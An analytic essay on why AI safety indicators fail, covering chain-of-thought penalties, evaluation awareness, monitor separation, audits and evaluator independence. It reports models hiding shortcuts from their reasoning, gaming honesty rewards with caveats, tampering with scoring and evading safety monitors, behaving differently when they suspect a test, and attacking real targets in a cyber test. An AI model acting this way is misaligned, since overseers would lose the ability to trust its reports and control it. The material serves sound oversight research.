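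Google disclosed in October 2026 that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report, which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

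If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 | Up 26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | Down 10% |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | Four times as many |

A dashboard would have shown a 10% improvement if it counted admitted shortcuts and 61% if it counted the relevant words. The figures probably differ because the model used fewer of those words even when it still mentioned a shortcut. Google could tell that things had got worse only because it also examined the solutions.

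In a comparable run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the wording disappear, though it is only one comparison. It's less clear that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since a model can also learn more of them in ordinary training.

Keeping a model's reasoning out of the scoring may not be enough to keep it reliable as an indicator. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small training experiments, found that penalising a model when its final answer mentioned a kind of cheating also removed the mention from its reasoning. The experiments used toy tasks, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a large model.

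Rewards for good behaviour can have the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It was also writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training tasks. An indicator that counted caveats would have wrongly shown the model becoming more honest.

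What a model learns this way can carry over to other situations. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments (tasks with automatic scoring) in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

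### Keeping monitors out of training

Developers try to avoid this by not training on the signals they use for oversight. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes how the company did this for Mythos Preview. The update calls it "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, when a model learns to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way that doesn't reflect its behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose a monitor finds that agents delete other people's files when they tidy up after a task. Under Anthropic's method, staff look for the cause, then build a simple test that reproduces the problem. They try possible fixes on that test, and the training examples for the fix come from situations different from both those in the test and those the monitor found. Nobody trains on the monitor or adjusts the fix to reduce what it flags, so if it flags fewer deletions afterwards, the model has probably improved.

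Anthropic added several training environments for Mythos Preview after seeing problems of this kind in early internal use. These environments reward the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the task. In the bug-fixing example, this would remove the 0.9 reward that made the silent shortcut attractive.

Anthropic rated the risk that Mythos Preview had "Goodharted" its alignment evaluations as low. Anthropic kept monitoring separate from training, which is a good reason for that rating, but the separation was incomplete. Monitoring results still influence which problems staff work on, and Anthropic acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting training in response to evaluations could have much the same effect as training on them. Its tests also indicated that the monitoring used during training would not withstand repeated optimisation against it, so a failure of the separation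 could matter a lot.

There was one such failure, a technical error that let the reward code read Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and some science and mathematics. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. Earlier models also influenced its reasoning, because it learned partly from their transcripts, and the first models in that chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

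Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. (CoT is chain of thought, the written reasoning.) It argues that the error significantly reduces confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. Anthropic's low rating is compatible with this because it covered the company's alignment evaluations as a whole. A company that relied mainly on reading the reasoning would have more cause for concern.

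In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system, partly to make such accidents less likely. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including rewarded cheating and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

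A monitor can also influence training just by ending a task. After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks attempts to break out of the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The model learns nothing from this in an evaluation. In training, ending the task could deprive the model of its reward, which would penalise only detected attempts. Anthropic therefore added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments, "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". It gave no details of the modification.

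A company could discard flagged attempts without counting them for or against the model. This removes the penalty, but training still favors attempts that the classifier misses, because those that succeed earn a reward. Any arrangement that acts on a monitor's output during training lets that output influence what the model learns. The company can only weaken this influence, and it has to weigh doing so against the danger of letting a break-out continue.

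### What 96% suspicion does to a misconduct rate

The second route affects indicators even if training was clean. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

The misconduct rate in such a test mixes two rates:

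measured rate = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₂,

where s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, m₁ is the misconduct rate in those runs, and m₂ is the rate in the others.

Suppose a test finds misconduct in ten of 1,000 runs, a rate of 1%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of runs (s), it suspected nothing in only 40. The misconduct rate in those 40 runs (m₂) would be 25% if they included all ten cases, and might be close to zero if they included none. If the model suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, the same 1% test result is consistent with a misconduct rate there of anywhere from about 0.1% to 22.5%.

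The evaluator could separate the two groups and report both rates, but 40 runs is a small sample. By the rule of three, finding no misconduct in them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The 40 runs may also be unrepresentative, for example because they involved the simplest tasks and gave the system little incentive to misbehave.

This calculation shows only how much a low rate could conceal. A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily believe that it is, and a cautious model might consider the possibility in most of its ordinary work too. If it did so in 96% of real tasks, and acted on it in the same way, the test would be fairly representative. The 96% should therefore be compared with the same measurement from real use.

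In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A detection rate measured on last year's models may therefore overstate how often monitors catch this year's.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

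There is evidence that they do. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's study, says that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were monitored. *why do models task game*, a study of models that exploit the way a task is scored, found that the behaviour of one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, depended causally on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between suspicion of being tested and good behaviour, which could arise if the tests that look most artificial are also the easiest to pass.

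Anthropic has also looked for the effect inside its models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show the direction or size of the effect. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise have carried out, or it might just add a sentence to its answer.

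A model that suspects it is being tested could even behave worse. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in replications, the model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it believed this, a test that looked artificial might produce more misconduct than real work would.

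But other results from the same investigation suggest that whether the model believed it was in a simulation made little difference. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model may not have believed this, but Järviniemi and colleagues also found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. They describe its reasons for thinking otherwise as invalid, and found similar results in models from other developers. The talk of simulation may therefore have accompanied the attacks without causing them.

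The evidence probably differs because the models and situations differ, so there is no reason to expect one answer for all of them. This variation makes it hard to interpret an improvement from one model to the next. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. If both changed at once, the attack rate alone can't show which one explains it.

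Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because an agent can be wrong about what is simulated, as Mythos 5 was. Good conduct is weaker evidence when the model suspects a simulation, since it might behave differently without that suspicion.

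### Reasons that only look compliant

A model can also produce a misleading record without being trained on the indicator or showing any sign that it suspects a test. Many companies require an AI system to explain its decisions, then count the decisions that come with an explanation. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) examined whether such explanations contain anything useful.

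Researchers gave 300 invented banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts, to the language model Llama 3.1 70B. For each case, the model had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline, and give reasons. In one version, the only control was a written policy that the model interpreted itself. In the other, software outside the model also decided some clear-cut cases by fixed rules and rejected explanations that were too short or repetitive. The researchers repeated both versions under three kinds of stress, for a total of 2,400 decisions.

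They focused on deferrals, where a person has to take over and needs to know what is missing. They used a checklist to score each deferral from 0 to 1 on whether it named details of the case and on whether it explained why those details prevented a decision. A deferral that scored below 0.3 on either counted as empty. One empty deferral stated that the case needed further review "due to the complexity of the situation" and that more information might be necessary, without specifying what information.

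| | Written policy only | With fixed rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty deferrals, normal cases | 27% | 7% |
| Empty deferrals, cases with missing information | 45% | 9% |
| Correct decisions, normal cases | 42% | 91% |
| Correct decisions, cases with missing information | 33% | 39% |

Counting deferrals with a written reason would not have revealed the difference, because the empty deferrals had written reasons too. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a system explains its deferrals. When information was missing, the version with fixed rules explained its deferrals well but still got most decisions wrong.

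The 27% figure is uncertain because the model rarely deferred under the written policy. The figure would be consistent with about three empty deferrals out of 11. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant for normal cases (p = 0.16), but it was for cases with missing information (p = 0.004).

The fixed rules didn't make the model write better reasons. When a rule deferred a case, the software filled in a template that cited the exact figures, and the researchers gave every such deferral a perfect score without applying the checklist. About 41% of the deferrals the model still wrote itself were empty. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the study's design, since the researchers also used rules about risk scores and warning flags to define the correct decisions. The study is good evidence for taking clear-cut cases away from the model, but it tested only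 one model on synthetic cases.

The checklist gives points for surface features, including phrases such as "due to", words such as "would", and length. The empty deferral quoted above scored 0.45 for explanation, well over the pass mark, and failed only because it named no details. A company that trained a model to score well on this checklist would probably get longer deferrals with more of these phrases. It could learn more by giving a sample of deferrals to the staff who resolve the cases and checking whether they can tell which document to ask for.

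## What makes indicators harder to game?

People are least likely to game an indicator if no one acts on it, but then there is little point in measuring it. Organisations that act on their indicators can pair each one with another that gets worse if people cheat, audit at random, have someone with no stake in the result do the measuring, hide or change the tests, and read individual cases as well as the totals. Each remedy prevents some kinds of gaming but has drawbacks.

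### Pairing speed with errors

Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, advised managers in the 1980s to measure an effect together with its likely side effect. A manager who watches only inventory levels may cut them until the factory runs out of parts, so Grove recommended counting shortages too.

The invented company could pair the time reviewers take to decide on a flag with the share of dismissed flags that turn out to have been serious. A reviewer who dismisses flags unread would shorten the decision time but raise the share of dismissals that were serious. The company would see that increase only if somebody reopened dismissed flags.

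Suppose reviewers dismiss 400 flags a month and a colleague re-reads 40 of them, picked at random. If 2% of dismissals are wrong when reviewers are careful and 10% are wrong when they are hurried, the colleague has about a 5% chance of finding three or more mistakes in the careful team's sample and a 78% chance in the hurried team's. At ten minutes a flag, the check takes less than seven hours a month.

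A pair of indicators catches only the side effects its designer thought of. Counting deaths and readmissions alongside English waiting times, for example, would have missed the patients in Bristol who lost their sight. Reviewers could likewise score well on both speed and accuracy by leaving the hardest flags for someone else. Managers should set a minimum standard for each indicator, since averaging the two could hide a rise in errors.

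### When does honesty pay?

Random audits work by making cheating a bad bet. Let G be what someone gains by falsifying a case, p the chance that an auditor examines it, d the chance that the audit exposes the falsification, and F the penalty. For someone who weighs nothing else, honesty pays when

p × d × F > G.

If a violation brings a gain of 10 and the penalty is 100, auditors have to examine more than 10% of cases to deter violations. If they find only half of the violations in the cases they examine, they have to examine more than 20%.

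Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits needed, so very large penalties look like a bargain. The trouble is that auditors make mistakes. If they wrongly penalise an honest case with probability f, the condition becomes

p × (d − f) × F > G.

With d at 50% and f at 10%, the required audit rate rises from 20% to 25%. Honest staff lose an average of 2.5 per case, so some of them will avoid the work.

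In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data, and each may be tempted to raise its score without improving the model. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) derive one level of enforcement below which organisations benefit from harmful gaming, and another above which sanctions discourage useful cooperation. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it gives little indication of where those levels lie for real organisations.

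The condition can fail in several ways:

- **The penalty is too small.** With a penalty of 15 and audits that find half of violations, the expected penalty is 7.5 even if auditors examine every case. Cheating for a gain of 10 still pays. New York's cap on fines for a continuing violation of its hiring law could have this effect on a large employer.
- **The penalty doesn't grow with the number of violations.** Someone who falsifies 20 flags gains 200. If auditors examine 20% of cases and find half of the violations, they will catch that person at least once with a probability of 88%, but a single penalty of 100 still leaves a profit.
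- **One person gains and another pays.** A manager may collect a bonus for a good figure and leave the company to pay the fine two years later.
- **The auditor depends on the company.** Suppose auditors find half of the violations but report only one in five of those they find, because they want next year's contract. The expected penalty is then 10 even if they audit everything, which only equals the gain.

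The condition also assumes that the cheater is a person who can weigh a penalty. Penalising an AI agent in training for what an audit finds is risky because, as the previous section explained, the agent may learn to avoid detection.

Field evidence suggests that frequent audits reduce cheating by people. The economist Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending, meaning the gap between reported costs and engineers' estimates, by about eight percentage points. A lot of money still went missing, and some of the corruption seems to have moved into hiring relatives. The villages knew the audit was coming, so the experiment did not test the effect of surprise.

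Unannounced checks make an indicator harder to game when people can behave well for a short time. English hospitals, for example, cancelled operations during the period when emergency waits were measured. If everyone knows when the auditors will come, auditing 20% of weeks doesn't show how people behave in the other weeks.

### Who measures, and who pays them?

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and those firms routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a large experiment in which, for a random group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat a sample of the measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the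 plants polluted less. Because the economists changed several things at once, it isn't clear which one mattered most.

Assessment of AI companies still resembles the old system in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund. This would stop a single company from cutting off funding to an auditor it disliked, but the companies together could still shrink the fund, and somebody would have to decide who audits whom.

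Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, agree that making an auditor's fee independent of the result isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company and auditing firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other industries often set the threshold for heavy reliance at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that served only leading AI companies would need at least ten clients to stay at 10%, and there may not be that many such companies. The paper calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

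### What AEF-1 requires

The first standard for this work is AEF-1, dated 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. Evaluators who follow it complete a checklist on their independence, access and transparency. For example, they confirm that the company they evaluate had no organisational or financial control over them, and they disclose potential conflicts of interest.

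AEF-1 is a voluntary standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) links to work by three early adopters, Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three are evaluators, so their adoption binds them but not the AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues note that the standard covers access to AI systems, data and documentation but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the systems.

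Joe Bak-Coleman, its sharpest critic so far, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many of the Forum's twelve members share funders and staff with the AI industry. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that the checklist question about working for the company or its direct competitors covers only the period of the evaluation. Someone who left last month, or who has a job offer from the company, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

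This happened in METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, where the answer to the employment question was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have reported the talks, although the question didn't require it. That is to METR's credit, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have completed the same checklist without mentioning the talks.

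Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor of the company being assessed from controlling the evaluator, though it requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake. The example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

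Longer cooling-off periods would deal with some of these problems, but few people both understand the most advanced AI systems and have never worked for a company that makes them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which recent employees may do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

### Four levels of assurance

An independent auditor can still miss almost everything if they see very little. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

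| Level | What auditors get | What they could find | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with deeper access, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
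| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, logs and sites by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

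The levels differ in how easily a company can game the audit. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word, so a company could mislead them by leaving things out. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which makes selective reporting riskier. At AAL-3, someone other than the company has to pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea, but they also have more experience with it than most people.

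The closest thing to AAL-2 in practice may be a pilot in which outside assessors work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors and includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's work would fit AAL-2 based on length alone, and Transluce's would fit AAL-1, but the level also depends on what the assessors are allowed to see.

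How much access evaluators should get is disputed. In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, more than 100 signatories ask companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's pilot falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

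### Tests that nobody has seen

Companies can't tune their systems to a test's questions while those questions stay hidden. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on auditors' test material. Auditors can also plant a distinctive string of text in this material. If a later model can reproduce the string, the material has probably leaked into its training data.

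Many evaluators mix public and hidden questions, because public ones let outsiders see what the test involves. The hidden questions need enough weight that tuning to the public ones doesn't raise the combined score. Suppose a vendor can tune its monitor to gain 10 points on the public test while losing 3 on the hidden one. If the two count equally, the combined score rises by 3.5 points. The tuning lowers the combined score only if the hidden test makes up more than about 77% of it (10 ÷ 13). Kim and colleagues propose an index for this kind of trade-off, which measures how far a participant can raise its score for each unit of real harm.

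Hidden tests become easier to game with use, because every score an evaluator reports reveals a little about the questions. A developer who can submit a hundred versions will learn a lot. Evaluators can limit submissions, or report a new score only when it beats the old one by a clear margin. They also have to keep writing new questions, which makes it hard to compare this year's score with last year's. Reusing a small secret set of questions every year makes the comparison easier, but the set could leak.

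### Reading the cases behind the number

Someone who reads whole cases can notice problems that no indicator covers. Suppose a reviewer at the invented company closes a serious flag in two hours, well within the target, and logs a written reason. The case counts as a success on speed, completeness and the presence of an explanation. Someone who reads the full record would see that the reviewer asked the agent whether its own change was safe and pasted in the answer.

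Audits at AAL-2 include this kind of reading. Auditors review release checklists, escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff about how decisions really happen. The comprehension audits described earlier do something similar for research work.

Case review is slow and depends on the reviewer's judgement, and 20 cases can't show a trend. Managers shouldn't choose the cases. A sensible mix might be ten chosen at random, including cases that the indicators count as successes, and ten that staff outside the team found troubling. If reviewers keep finding the same problem, the company can build an indicator for it.

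### Should companies publish their exact metrics?

People can check a figure only if they know how its owner calculated it, which is one reason to publish the method. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that details let readers interpret a result correctly, judge its limits and repeat the test. But the same details can also show a company what to optimise, and show an attacker or an AI system where the gaps are. For example, Anthropic's published sampling rates let outsiders calculate how weak some of its monitoring was, and a model trained on text from the internet could learn the same thing.

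*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the modern view of secrecy in computer security to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on it, because any flaw is still there for someone to find and the owner has a false sense of safety.

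The principle also applies well to random audits. A company can announce that it re-reads 10% of dismissed flags, as long as nobody can predict which 10%. The random draw serves as the key. If the audit rate is high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, announcing it should strengthen the deterrent. If the rate is too low, people can learn from the announcement that cheating is worth the risk, which is a reason to raise the rate.

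It carries over less well to test questions and to known gaps in coverage. A company can't replace a set of expert-written biology questions as quickly as a cipher key. UK AISI summarises the Canadian position as maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, with exceptions for details such as dangerous biological data or ways around a model's safeguards. For gaps, security researchers usually tell the owner first and publish after a delay, to allow time for a fix. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants its assessors to work this way. The delay needs a fixed end, or a company could keep an embarrassing finding private by never finishing the repair.

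So most of the disagreement is about particular details, and UK AISI lists what evaluators should share as an open question. Definitions, denominators, past results and audit rates seem safe to publish in most cases, and without them readers can learn almost nothing from a published percentage.

### Should crossing a threshold stop the work?

People who want automatic consequences worry that if nobody has committed to a response before an indicator shows a problem, executives close to a launch will have a plausible reason to treat the case as an exception. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but neither has proposed a value at which it would slow down. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would have a fixed consequence. They also list proposals by others, such as caps on the computing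 power used to make AI more capable and a mandatory delay before a new model may do AI research.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes software that would score a planned use of AI from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and deny permission if any score fell below its threshold. Nobody has tested the scheme, and its formula shows how easily a precise rule can go wrong. It defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet a system passes only if that score is high enough. Presumably a high score is meant to indicate low risk, but software would apply the rule as written. The scheme would also store a digital fingerprint of every document, which would show whether the document had been changed since, but not whether it was true in the first place.

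The opposing view is that a fixed threshold soon stops matching the danger it stands for. Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Bodkin and colleagues report that researchers in the survey nevertheless doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying worry that AI might improve itself explosively. For example, a limit on the share of code that AI writes would be easy to check, but a company could exceed it while people still made every important decision, or stay below it while AI chose the experiments.

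Automatic consequences also give teams more reason to hide bad results. If a red result blocks a team's launch, the gain from hiding it might rise from 10 to 100. With a penalty of 100 and audits that find half of violations, the expected penalty is at most 50, so no audit rate would be enough to deter hiding. Some red results also occur by chance. An indicator with a 5% chance each month of crossing its threshold by accident has a 46% chance of doing so at least once a year. If a stop also requires a second, independent measurement with the same 5% chance to cross in the same month, the yearly chance of an accidental stop falls to about 3%.

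These objections apply more strongly to automatic shutdowns than to automatic responses in general. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's scheme makes an inspection automatic and leaves the most serious decisions to people. An AI company could go a little further by pausing the riskiest work when an indicator turns red and resuming it only if someone outside the project signs a written reason. Executives could still decide that a particular case is different, but they would have to explain why in writing, and an auditor could later read the explanation. For automated AI research, where nobody knows the right threshold, a modest trigger like this seems easier to defend than a permanent red line or no trigger at all.

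### Eight indicators for an AI developer

The table combines the indicators and remedies discussed so far. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a set. Each developer would have to derive the thresholds from its own risk model.

| Indicator | What it shows | Likeliest distortion | Paired check | Action if it is poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of high-stakes actions that a monitor examines | Whether monitoring reaches the dangerous work | Leaving systems or accounts off the list | Compare the list with access keys and computing bills; send test signals from every type of account | Agents lose access to the unmonitored system |
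| Share of planted problems that reach someone who can act | Whether the whole chain of safeguards works | Planting easy or familiar problems | New hidden problems written by outsiders; the false-alarm rate | Cut agents' permissions until the share recovers |
| Time from a serious flag to a decision | Whether help arrives before the damage | Dismissing flags unread or relabelling them as minor | Random second reading of dismissed and minor flags | Add reviewers or slow the agents down |
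| Share of warranted escalations that lead to a correction | Whether managers act on warnings | Calling inconvenient warnings unwarranted | An outsider judges a random sample | The board sees each open case with its owner's name |
| Reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate | Whether people use their own judgement | Telling reviewers when tests are coming | Unannounced retest with new cases | Training if skill is low; protection for objectors if they hold back |
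| Activity exempt from normal rules | Who can get around the safeguards | Informal permission that nobody records | Compare the exception record with what agents actually did | Exemptions end unless someone outside the project renews them |
| Defects found later, by level of review | What the safeguards missed | Not looking for defects | Re-examine a fixed random share of accepted work | More review for that type of work |
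| Misconduct rate in alignment tests | How a model behaves under temptation | Training on the tests; a model that suspects a test | Share of runs with suspicion, compared with real use | Investigate, and do not rely on the test alone for a release |
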